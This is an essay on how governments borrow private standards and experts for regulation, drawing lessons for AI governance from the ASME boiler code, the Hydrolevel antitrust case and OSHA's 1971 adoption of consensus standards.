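# How private standards bodies, evaluators and auditors supply the people and frameworks for AI regulation

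## How private rules and experts enter government

Regulatory borrowing is a government's use of rules, tests, organisations or people that private bodies developed first. It is common in technology regulation. A legislature that wants safer boilers, banks or AI systems needs a definition of "safe" that a firm can follow and an inspector can check, and few people outside the industry know enough to write one. By the time the legislature acts, people inside the industry have often written one for their own purposes. The government can use that work, or it can recruit experts and start afresh, which may take years.

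The private rules available to government are often voluntary standards. Hundreds of standards bodies, which are private organisations, write technical rules through committees. Coglianese points out in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* that many of their provisions read like public regulation. For example, the fire code of the National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, forbids open flames inside a crop maze. A standard that a committee agrees on through an open process is called a voluntary consensus standard. Firms don't have to follow it until a law adopts it, but many do because contracts refer to such standards and courts use them to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. Coglianese also warns that because businesses largely control these organisations, there is a risk of capture, meaning that a committee or a regulator ends up serving the firms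 it is meant to constrain. This risk is more worrying once the committee's text becomes law.

### Routes for rules

Incorporation by reference is the best-documented route. A regulation cites an outside document, which gains the force of law without being reprinted in the regulation. Bremer's *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* explains the 1966 provision that allows this in the United States. Material that is "reasonably available" to the people it affects counts as published once the Director of the Federal Register approves the citation. The federal safety rule for toddler beds, for example, cites a standard from the private body ASTM International. The citation must specify an edition. Committees typically revise their standards every two to five years, but the cited edition stays in force until the agency amends its rule.

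Under a presumption of conformity, regulators assume that a firm following a recognised standard meets the law, unless someone shows otherwise. The standard remains voluntary. A firm may use another method, but it must then prove that it complies. EU law applies this presumption to toy makers that follow the European toy standards.

A safe harbour protects companies from liability. Ohio, for example, gives a company a defence in data breach lawsuits if it followed one of several named cybersecurity frameworks.

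Lawmakers can also copy the text of a private standard. Two small towns in Texas adopted a model building code that a private body had written for governments to adopt, and a local activist then posted it online. The developer sued, but in 2002 a federal appeals court sided with the activist, ruling that nobody can hold copyright in the code as enacted law, although the developer kept its copyright in the model code. Bremer finds it hard to see what that left the developer, because the two texts were practically identical.

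Finally, a government can give a private body legal power of its own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

These arrangements differ most in who controls the rule after adoption. A town that copies a code owns its text and must maintain it. An agency that cites a standard depends on a committee for the next edition, but can decline to adopt it. Where the private body holds legal power, it starts revisions and punishes breaches itself, and the government only supervises.

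### Routes for people

Agencies also need people who can read technical documents, run tests and recognise a bad answer. The simplest way to get them is to hire them, as the Securities and Exchange Commission has done by repeatedly choosing its chief accountant from the large audit firms. Agencies can also borrow staff through secondments. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American universities and some non-profit organisations lend staff to federal agencies for a limited term.

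Advisory committees bring in outsiders who keep their jobs outside government. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, drew on information from a committee set up solely to study coke oven emissions when it proposed a limit on these cancer-causing emissions in July 1975. NACOSH, a permanent committee that advises on occupational safety and health in general, listed twelve members in one of its reports: four representing the public and two each representing management, labour, the safety professions and the health professions.

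The last route gives public authority to private inspectors. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf.

These people differ widely in how closely they remain tied to industry. A new hire works for the government but may hope for a later job outside it. A seconded expert expects to return to industry. Committee members never left it, and the firm under inspection pays the aircraft inspector's salary. People with closer ties are likely to have more current knowledge, but their independence is harder to rely on.

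### The American preference for private standards

Over four decades, the United States turned borrowing private standards from an option into a default. An early case for borrowing came from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions. Its *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation* (1978), better known as Recommendation 78-4, argues that members of technical committees often have knowledge that agency staff lack, so working with them may produce adequate rules faster.

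The recommendation nevertheless includes many cautions. Committees had written some standards when their procedures were less open, and others without any accident data. Consumers, employees and small businesses were hard to involve. Seeking consensus could produce a standard that suited business but not regulation. ACUS therefore wanted agencies to judge each standard case by case, considering, among other things, injuries from products that had complied with it. It also said that a standard that embodies judgement ordinarily needs closer scrutiny than one that fixes a unit or a test method. Measuring a hazard is mostly an empirical matter, but a committee of engineers has no special claim to choose how much of it to tolerate.

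Under one of the recommended techniques, an agency keeps a general legal requirement and declares in a "regulatory guide" that following a named private standard is an acceptable way to meet it. This is close to a presumption of conformity.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". The act wrote into law a policy already in Circular A-119 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office. To qualify, a body's process must have openness, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal, and general agreement, which need not be unanimous.

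In its latest revision of the circular, OMB (2016) kept a "strong preference" for such standards over the government's own. An agency may still use a government standard where no private one exists, or where using a private one would conflict with the law or serve the agency's purpose less well. The revision also left agencies free to use private standards that never went through a full consensus process, which commenters had wanted particularly for emerging technologies. This matters for AI because much of the detailed safety material comes from single companies and small groups of evaluators.

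Officials' role on the private committees changed too. In 1978 ACUS wanted agency representatives to have no vote, and wanted employees who had helped write a standard to stay out of the later decision on adopting it if anyone else had the expertise. By 2016 OMB was encouraging agencies to participate fully, including by voting and sitting on the boards of standards bodies. People therefore move in both directions between government and standards bodies, and an agency may end up judging a text that its own staff helped draft.

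Federal regulations borrow heavily from existing standards. On 16 November 2026, the *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database* kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held 20,562 records of incorporation in federal regulations, up from a little over 17,000 in January 2018. Neither total is an exact count of private rules that became law. The records include documents that the government wrote, such as the Postal Service's mailing manuals, and omit some large categories, such as federal directives on aircraft repairs. They also list the same standard again each time a different regulation cites it. The 2026 records cover 8,719 different standards, which is a better guide to how many documents are involved but still somewhat high as a count of private ones.

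Federal agencies rarely reject an available private standard openly. According to the *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek 2025), the 23 reporting agencies added two standards of their own in place of available private ones in fiscal year 2024, bringing the number in use to 83. That total excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report separately. The number is probably low partly because agencies help develop private standards, which gives them less reason to reject those standards later. In the same year, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff helped with voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards.

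### The argument for AI

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early and detailed case for using international standards bodies to govern AI. Cihon argued that these bodies suit a field in which knowledge is scarce, because their members must argue on technical grounds and their procedures are designed to settle disagreement. Cihon also argued that they let researchers influence binding rules without leaving research for a government job.

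Firms can face legal and commercial pressure to follow "voluntary" standards. World Trade Organization members that regulate a product must use international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist. National laws cite these standards, governments write them into purchasing contracts, and multinational companies impose them on suppliers. Following a standard can also lower a firm's insurance premiums or help it in court.

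How far a standard spreads without outside pressure depends on the incentives behind it. Cihon distinguishes "network" standards from "enforced" ones. Telephone manufacturers want a network standard because a telephone is more useful if it can call other makes, and once they share one, nobody gains by leaving. A pollution limit is an enforced standard. Each firm saves money by ignoring it whatever the others do, which is a prisoner's dilemma, so the limit holds only if someone outside rewards compliance or punishes violations.

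Safety in basic AI research is one of the harder cases. A standard for it would govern a process inside the laboratory, far from any sale, so customers create little demand for one, and the trade rules cover only products and the processes tied to them. Cihon expected no such standard to emerge without concerted effort, and noted that the leading AI laboratories were then conspicuously absent from the standards committees.

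O’Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, one of whom, Jade Leung, later took a post at the British government's AI testing institute, turned the general observation into a path with four steps:

1. Safety experts in industry, working through informal networks, converge on good practices.
2. Private standards bodies turn some of these into formal standards, with procedural safeguards such as balanced membership and appeals.
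3. If the government passes regulation that the standards fit, they enter domestic law.
4. International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) try to harmonise the standards across countries.

This describes the usual American order of events (in the EU a general law often comes first and the standards follow), and the three say explicitly that they do not necessarily think it the best one. They claim that private standards are a main source of mandatory safety measures and will probably remain so. They conclude that people worried about advanced AI should join the committees, or build a new standards body, before the law arrives, because such institutions take years to grow. They see some benefit even if the law never arrives. A published standard gives outsiders a minimum against which to judge a developer, and American antitrust law treats genuine standard-setting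 more leniently than other cooperation between competitors.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge considerable drawbacks to private standard-setting. Industry employees fill many of the committee seats, which raises the risk of capture. The process favours uniformity over experiment, and it is slow, though faster than much of government. Private organisations answer to voters only indirectly, and their standards often cost hundreds of dollars each. Bremer reports that, in a study of federal pipeline safety rules, about two thirds of the incorporated standards were free to read online, but a complete set cost $9,477.85. Companies in the industry mostly own copies already, so the cost falls mainly on outsiders who want to know what the law requires of those companies.

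Cihon, replying to O'Keefe and colleagues, welcomed the proposal but added a limitation that seems more serious for AI than any of these. Standards spread good practice from leading firms to the rest, but it is "difficult for them to influence the vanguard", because the practices originate there. This is tolerable in most industries, where the worst accidents tend to happen at careless firms. But if the most capable AI systems pose the greatest danger, the committee would be basing its standards on the practices of the firms that most need constraint. A binding version could still help by stopping a leading firm from abandoning its own precautions under competitive pressure, but it would not supply precautions that nobody has invented yet.

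### What a list of successes cannot show

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, offered funding for case studies of standards that companies follow for social welfare. He hoped that AI companies would publicly commit to a safety standard, that backing out would then be embarrassing, and that a tighter version with stronger enforcement would later lay the groundwork for regulation. One question was whether voluntary standards had much record of influencing later law. Karnofsky asked for failures as well as successes, and named bond credit ratings as a good example of failure, but he was especially interested in cases where a private standard had helped to shape regulation. The call led to several dozen studies.

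Studying only the private schemes that became law creates a selection problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy has 1,000 voluntary schemes and 50 safety laws, and that 45 of the laws copied a scheme. A historian of the laws would find borrowing in 90% of them, but only 4.5% of the schemes became law. Studies of boilers or bank capital give the first kind of figure. People deciding whether to spend years on an AI standard need the second, which can't be calculated from successes alone.

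Bremer roughly estimates that federal regulations incorporate perhaps 2 to 4% of all private technical standards. In the pipeline study, the rules incorporated between 0.1% and 3.7% of the catalogue of each of the three bodies that supplied most of the cited documents. Bremer's estimate is probably too pessimistic a guide for AI safety, because many standards settle dimensions or file formats that no legislator will care about, and because it leaves out state law. The right comparison group and its size remain unclear.

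A second distortion is that agencies tend to incorporate standards that an industry already treats as authoritative. A law that adopts such a standard may require what most firms already do, so a later fall in accidents could have begun without it.

A private standard can last for decades and reach most of the world without needing a legal mandate. ISO 14001, a standard for managing a firm's effect on the environment, dates from 1996. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, although certifying a single facility could cost upwards of $100,000. Cihon attributes its spread to outside auditors and the wish for a good reputation, including with environmental regulators, and gives no role to a legal mandate. Some towns and military bases also adopted the standard for their own operations. Some government may have mandated it somewhere, so the example is imperfect, but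 the standard plainly did not need a mandate to spread. It brought better practices to middling firms that did not compete on their environmental record, but it left the larger environmental problems unsolved. The number of certifications shows how widely the standard was adopted, but it is weak evidence of how much pollution fell.

Sometimes the government examines a private standard and decides against relying on it. Reczek reproduces the Consumer Product Safety Commission's reasons in three such cases. The commission went beyond the ASTM standard for bunk beds to better protect children from entrapment. It found a private standard on lead in candle wicks technically unsound. None of the fourteen existing documents it reviewed for button battery packaging met Congress's labelling requirements, so it wrote its own text using parts of several. Private work still informed the public rule in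 these cases, so how much the government copies is a matter of degree.

Four questions help to place any particular case on that scale, and to tell a useful loan from a costly one:

- What did the government copy? It may have taken a whole text, a test method, or only the idea that a test should exist.
- Who moved? Experts may have joined the regulator, or stayed with their employers and advised it from there.
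- What changed on the way into law? Officials can tighten a threshold or drop an awkward clause, and a document written as advice reads differently once a breach carries a penalty.
- What happened afterwards? This covers the effect on safety, and also whether the regulator kept enough expertise to disagree with the people it had borrowed from.

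## Steam boilers: an engineers' code becomes state law

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. It can explode if the shell is too weak for the pressure, or if the water runs low and the metal overheats. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) the same year. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports more than 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade and about 100,000 working boilers in the country by 1890, which implies an average risk of at least one in 500 per boiler per year.

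### Insurers inspect first

The figures for 1880 came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which in 1866 became the first American company to insure boilers. Because it paid for explosions, it had a good reason to prevent them. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper written around the company's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch reported that inspection took about half of all boiler premiums and warned that any substantial cut in this spending risked a large rise in losses. The paper's tally for 1915 lists 178,992 defects, of which inspectors classed about 22,000 as dangerous.

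Insurers also began to specify how manufacturers should build boilers. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford drew up construction standards in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as its "uniform" specifications. But owners did not have to buy insurance, and railways mostly left their locomotives uninsured, although locomotive boilers had an especially bad record.

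### From Brockton to the first code

On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, the disaster led Massachusetts to establish a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. In ASME's other account, the society itself assembled the board in 1906, but the first version seems likelier because the board is a state body today. The rules were brief and included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers and guidelines for rivets.

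In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a boiler code for general use. Meier was also president of a boiler company and active in the manufacturers' association, according to Invention & Technology. That September ASME formed a committee chaired by John A. Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. Brennan lists seven other members: two boiler manufacturers, an iron and steel producer, an insurance engineer, two professors and another mechanical engineer. Nobody on the list represented the workers who tended boilers or the factories that bought them.

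Public and private bodies therefore influenced each other. Massachusetts wrote public rules in a field where insurers and manufacturers already had private ones, and a former member of its board then led the private committee whose code other states later adopted. It is less clear how much of the Massachusetts text Stevens's committee reused.

Some manufacturers opposed any limit on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements for locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, wrote to ASME in 1914 protesting "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accusing the society of trying to sabotage his company. He evidently expected the code to become mandatory soon.

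ASME published its boiler code in the spring of 1915 as *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*. The code grew from 114 small pages in that edition to more than 16,000 larger pages in the 2001 edition.

### What the code fixed

The code covered the materials a manufacturer could use, the thickness of the boiler's walls, and the safety valves, which release steam before the pressure gets too high. A stamp on the finished boiler showed that the manufacturer had built it to the code and that an inspector had checked it.

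The rule for wall thickness is based on simple mechanics. If a cylindrical drum is 60 inches across and holds steam at 150 pounds per square inch, the steam pushes the two halves of each one-inch-long ring of the drum apart with a force of 150 × 60 = 9,000 pounds. The wall on each side carries half of that, 4,500 pounds.

Now suppose that the steel breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and that the riveted seam keeps only 80% of the strength of solid plate. A wall *t* inches thick will then fail at 55,000 × 0.8 × *t* = 44,000*t* pounds. If the wall must be able to bear five times its working load, then

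44,000*t* = 5 × 4,500, so *t* ≈ 0.51 inches.

In general, *t* = *PRF* / *SE*, where *P* is the pressure, *R* the radius, *F* the factor of safety, *S* the strength of the steel and *E* the efficiency of the seam.

My numbers are only an illustration. In such a rule, tests can establish the strength of the steel and the seam, but the factor of safety is a judgement about how much to allow for corrosion, bad workmanship and careless operation. With a factor of four instead of five, the wall could be 0.41 inches thick, which saves a fifth of the steel. ACUS later said that this sort of choice needed closer scrutiny than a test method. The people making it here included two who sold boilers.

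### How states adopted it

Manufacturers who sold across state lines had a strong interest in a common code. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, described seeing a boiler that carried 22 stamps to satisfy every state with a boiler law.

California's Industrial Accident Commission copied the whole ASME code into its *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders*, after seven pages of orders. But the commission consulted more widely than ASME had. Its nine-member Los Angeles sub-committee included employees of two insurers, a boiler works and an electricity company, as well as a city inspector and representatives of the engineers and firemen who ran boilers.

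Other states told a board to write rules that followed the code. A 1925 bill in the Maine Legislature, *An Act to Create a Board of Boiler Rules*, required the board's rules to conform "as nearly as possible" to the code. This kept the engineering nearly intact, and the bill added legal provisions that a private code could not supply. Running a boiler without a permit would become a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $300 or up to 90 days in prison. Manufacturers would get six months' notice of stricter construction rules, and older boilers would have to meet separate rules for existing installations. The bill exempted some boilers altogether, including those on farms and heating boilers in small apartment houses.

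According to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, ASME formed a conference committee in October 1916 made up solely of representatives of states and cities that had adopted its boiler code or were about to.

Adoption still took most of a century. By 1982, 46 states had adopted the code, and ASME now counts 49, along with every Canadian province. South Carolina had no boiler law in 2005, when the National Board Bulletin described the effort to pass one.

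Current laws still depend on the private text. In Massachusetts, the General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules* lets the board write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization", and either kind has the force of law once the state fire marshal files it. Illinois incorporates the ASME code by reference. The latest version of its rule, the Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation of National Standards*, took effect on 13 April 2026 and adopts the 2025 edition of the code, excluding any later one.

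Some states leave an old edition in force for decades. The National Board's *ASME CSD-1 Requirements by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists which editions of CSD-1, a companion ASME standard on boiler controls and safety devices, states use. Kansas, Connecticut and New Mexico are still on the 1998 edition, while Oklahoma uses whichever edition is current. Kansas may miss 28 years of improvements, but a state that automatically follows the current edition gives up its chance to examine changes before they become law.

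### Insurers' inspectors with state commissions

A state that copied the code still needed people to enforce it. The Maine bill provided for a chief inspector and only two deputies, so it also gave public authority to people who already inspected boilers.

At an insurer's request, the chief inspector would commission the company's inspectors as "special inspectors" of the state bureau if they passed the same examination as the deputies. The state would pay them nothing, and a commission would lapse if its holder left the insurance business. Special inspectors would examine the boilers their employers insured, and the state would not inspect those boilers again. They could issue the permit an owner needed to operate a boiler and cancel it if the boiler became dangerous. The insurer had to send the state a copy of each annual internal inspection report within 30 days.

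This transferred a lot of power to employees of private firms, but the incentives were better than in most such arrangements. A special inspector who passed a bad boiler exposed their employer, the insurer, to the cost of an explosion. There was still pressure to be lenient, because insurers wanted to keep their customers and thirteen American companies were competing for boiler business by about 1916. The state's examination and the reports helped it limit that leniency.

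Insurers also had a say in the rules. One of the five seats on Maine's proposed board was for an insurer's representative, and others were for manufacturers, boiler owners and operating engineers, with the chief inspector as chair. Massachusetts divides the seats on its board the same way today, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules*.

A boiler built in Ohio and sold in another state needed an inspector whom both states trusted. So in June 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, began planning a body to set uniform qualifications for inspectors. On 2 December he and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. By 1924 it had commissioned 338 inspectors and authorised 75 manufacturers to register boilers, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp. Its members today are the chief inspectors of most states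 and Canadian provinces, and of many large cities.

Myers summed up the National Board's aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". In a 1921 statement that the Board reproduces, he also called it "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". This is a striking description from a public official, because the Board was an association of public officials and the committee was private. States could still refuse to adopt an edition of the code, but their inspectors had come to see the committee as the body that made the rules.

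### How much safety the code bought

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, and boiler explosions are no longer regular events, as they were in 1880. The code's contribution to this improvement is much harder to measure. An insurer made the early counts, and the National Board standardised its own accident reporting only in 1991, so no consistent data series covers the years before and after the code.

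There are also signs that boilers were already getting safer. The engineering book *Steam* reports 198 explosions in 1887 and puts the average for the previous ten years at about the same level as in 1880 and 1887. The number of boilers was growing quickly over that period, so the risk per boiler was probably falling decades before Brockton. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of nineteenth-century steamboats, found a similar pattern. A federal law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, but steamboat travel had been getting steadily safer from the beginning, and the government's boiler research may have helped more than its regulation.

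Boiler explosions in mid-nineteenth-century Britain led to inquiries and demands for action but no system of regular state inspection, according to *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Yet Fitch believed that boilers caused fewer casualties in England than in the United States. The statistics were thin, and Fitch may have been right to attribute the difference to slower industrial growth and less "hustle". Still, the comparison suggests that private inspection could achieve a good deal without state rules.

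The evidence from American locomotives suggests the opposite. Most were uninsured, and Fitch found that explosions fell after the federal railway regulator began requiring its approval for locomotives' design, construction and inspection. Fitch had only a year or two of data, but the drop fits the idea that legal force matters most where private incentives are weak.

Most modern boiler accidents have causes that a construction code can't address. Human error was the leading cause in both of the National Board's five-year studies from the 1990s onwards, according to ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports*. We would expect this if the code had largely solved the problem of weak boilers, but better steel and welding would have the same effect. I suspect the code deserves substantial credit for bringing careless manufacturers up to the standard of good ones, and less for the progress of the good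 ones.

### Hydrolevel: the code as a weapon against a competitor

Once the law relies on a private code, the people who interpret the code have power over every firm that must comply with it. The Maine Legislature's bill *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957) had the state's rules follow ASME's "amendments and interpretations" as well as the code itself. In 1971 two ASME committee members abused this power, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court, whose opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) is the source for this account.

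The product at issue was a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel supply before a boiler runs dry. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. A smaller firm, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so an instant cutoff could trip when the level was safe. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

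John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for heating boilers. Its chairman was T. R. Hardin, an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler, the insurer whose standards had preceded ASME's. The two men used their positions as follows:

1. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded it to draw a negative answer, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.
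2. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman of the subcommittee. By treating the reply as "unofficial", Hardin could write it without consulting the other members.
3. Hardin answered that a delay would leave no positive assurance against the water falling to a dangerous level. This was a bad argument, since a manufacturer could place the device higher up to allow for the delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on the society's stationery.
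4. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel found out several months later and demanded a correction. James was by then chairman of the subcommittee, which voted to confirm part of the original reply. ASME's letter of June 1972 said that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier reply and ended with a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. It had not discovered James's part in the first letter. That came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

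Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, while ASME kept contesting the case and lost.

The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Five of the six justices held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by people who act with its "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably take them to speak for it, even if the body neither approved of the conduct nor gained from it. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had endorsed its agents' conduct. The majority replied that this rule would give standards bodies a reason to know as little as possible about their own committees, which only they can supervise systematically. The sixth justice, Chief Justice Burger, ruled against ASME on the narrower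 ground that the jury had found that it did endorse the conduct.

Justice Powell pointed out in his dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the society to ruinous damages. The trial court had awarded more than $7 million, which the appeals court found excessive. Powell worried that ASME might stop answering questions to protect itself.

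ASME instead began to publish all written inquiries about its codes, together with its replies. While reviewing them before publication, it found and corrected a few technical errors. It also told readers that it would reconsider an interpretation if new information emerged. The reform was sensible because a reply like Hardin's would be much harder to use once competitors and other engineers could read it and object.

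It did not change who sat on the committees. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that in November 1973, after the Hydrolevel affair had begun, a McDonnell & Miller executive had recommended keeping James on, crediting much of the company's success to his talent for getting code committees to "legislate" for its products. Antitrust law can address such influence when it injures a competitor, who has a reason to sue. If an interpretation were too lax but suited every manufacturer equally, no competitor would have that reason.

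## Workplace safety: a regulator copies thousands of standards at once

The boiler code took most of a century to spread from state to state. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, adopted thousands of private standards in a single notice on 29 May 1971, a month after opening. Congress had created the agency through the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, when many states did little to protect workers. According to *A Short History of Private and Public Activities*, a chapter of a study written for Congress, a 1968 survey found that most states employed more game wardens than safety inspectors.

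### The two-year shortcut

Congress wanted the agency to have rules to enforce from the start. Section 6(a) of the act, which OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* reproduces, told the Secretary of Labor to turn two kinds of existing standard into binding rules within two years. A "national consensus standard" came from a private body whose procedures showed that the people affected had reached substantial agreement. An "established Federal standard" was a rule the government already applied to a narrower group, such as federal contractors. The Secretary could leave out a standard after determining that it would not improve the safety or health of particular employees. If two standards conflicted, the Secretary had to choose the more protective one.

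The usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments, did not apply. OSHA justified this in its May 1971 notice, *National Consensus Standards and Established Federal Standards*, by saying that industry already knew the standards and that interested people had already had a chance to give their views on them.

That was only partly true. The consensus standards came from the National Fire Protection Association and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves standards that committees develop. A 15-member ANSI board decided whether a committee had reached consensus. Nine members came from industry, three from government, two from universities and one from a consumer organisation. Several unions belonged to ANSI, but none of the board's seats was for labour. The board did not publish the committees' votes or how much weight it gave them.

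*Liberalism at Work*, Charles Noble's history of OSHA, counts more than 4,000 general industry standards in the agency's first year, plus rules for particular industries such as construction. Other counts reach 10,000, probably because one standard can contain dozens of separate requirements.

OSHA adopted the texts of the standards but did not bring in most of the people who had written them. MacLaury (1984), the Labor Department's historian, describes the department's Bureau of Labor Standards as the nucleus of the new agency. The bureau's director, George Guenther, who had once run a hosiery company and came to Washington from Pennsylvania's labour department, became OSHA's first head. Probably few of the agency's staff knew why a committee had written a particular clause, or whether it still mattered.

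### Toilet seats and ladders

Some of the clauses were absurd as federal law. Time quoted a rule requiring every toilet to have a hinged seat, with an open front if the employer installed it after June 1973, and another stating that black streaks in western hemlock were not a defect in a wooden ladder. A rule on welding equipment ended with the words "Keep children away when using."

These clauses made more sense in their original setting. A ladder manufacturer can use a detailed specification for hemlock, but an employer who buys a ladder can't check whether it meets that specification. Other provisions protected machinery or the general public. OSHA kept most of the wording but changed who had to comply and the consequences of not complying.

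Small firms suffered most from this. Many large companies already had safety programmes and knew the consensus standards, according to the Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*, though even they were uneasy about inspectors enforcing the standards as law. In 1972 small-business owners, starting in Wyoming, flooded Congress with complaints, some of which OSHA dismissed as rumours. Members introduced more than 80 bills to limit the agency. Congress twice passed an exemption for small employers, but President Nixon vetoed the spending bills that contained it. EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety* reports that a former OSHA employee found this ironic, because industry had argued against a federal law by saying that businesses already followed the consensus standards.

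It is hard to divide the blame between Congress and the agency. Regulation's *In Search of OSHA* (1977) traces the trouble to the act, because Congress had argued about the structure of the new system and paid little attention to what its standards should achieve. The act ordered the adoption, but it also allowed two years for the work and let the Secretary leave out useless standards. OSHA could have used that time to sort them.

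OSHA sorted through the standards after adopting them. Congress ordered the agency to remove "nuisance standards", and in 1977 its new head, Eula Bingham, announced a programme of "common sense priorities". Bingham, an occupational health scientist from the University of Cincinnati, had learned how OSHA worked by serving on its advisory committees. According to the Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*, she told inspectors to ignore violations unrelated to safety or health while staff reviewed the rules.

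In October 1978 OSHA revoked 932 provisions, of which 607 were general and 325 applied to barrel-making, bakeries and laundries. Time gave the total as 928, and Noble gives 982, which may be a misprint of Time's figure. The most common reason for revoking a provision was unnecessary detail, followed by overlap with a more general rule. Some of the texts were also very old. The bakery rules, for example, came from a 1947 standard that ANSI had revised in 1971.

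The agency had proposed to cut about 1,100 provisions, but it kept some of them because of public comments. For instance, it kept two rules on overloaded floors after commenters described floors that had collapsed and injured workers. Section 6(a) had allowed OSHA to skip this scrutiny seven years earlier.

### When "should" became law

In an ANSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. OSHA stated in its 1971 notice that it was adopting only the mandatory provisions. But nearly 200 advisory provisions ended up in the general industry rules, and more came in through documents that the rules cited. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) describes the resulting problems.

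OSHA at first treated provisions worded with "should" as binding. Employers objected that section 6(a) allowed it to adopt consensus standards only without changes, and most of the appeals courts that heard such cases agreed. In 1978 one court reasoned that the private body's members had reached substantial agreement only on a recommendation, so OSHA could not claim their consensus for a requirement.

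Under the ANSI standard for scaffolds, platforms more than ten feet high "should" have had guardrails. OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in its own rule, and in 1977 an appeals court held that rule invalid because it departed from the consensus text.

OSHA then turned to the act's general duty, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards. It used the advisory provisions as evidence that a hazard was recognised. But the review commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations ruled that the agency could not use the general duty for a hazard that an advisory provision already addressed, so these unenforceable provisions left workers worse off than if there had been no provision at all.

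In 1984 OSHA revoked 153 of the 194 advisory provisions it had considered for removal. It kept the other 41 because they were useful guidance or because a mandatory rule made no sense without them. Of the 58 commenters, 18 opposed the revocation, and 12 of those, including the oil company Phillips Petroleum, wanted OSHA to replace the advice with binding rules. Today OSHA treats only the mandatory provisions of a cited standard as law.

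According to OSHA's *Safety and health standards*, the agency's rules still cited a 1942 standard for drinking fountains more than 60 years after its publication. The standard's issuer had withdrawn it in 1972, and all ten of its recommendations were advisory, using the word "should".

### How the hygienists' limits became law

The chemical exposure limits have had a longer effect than the standards for toilet seats. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is a private professional association that government hygienists founded in 1938. It publishes "threshold limit values", which are suggested limits on a worker's average exposure to a substance over an eight-hour day. By 1968 it had nearly 400, adopted by a vote of its members, and it called them guides for controlling health hazards.

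The hygienists' limits became law in two steps. In 1969 the Bureau of Labor Standards applied the 1968 list to firms with federal contracts under an older statute, the Walsh-Healey Act. That made the limits "established Federal standards", so in 1971 OSHA could extend them to general industry without deciding whether the hygienists' vote counted as a national consensus. A smaller set, for about 20 substances, came from ANSI.

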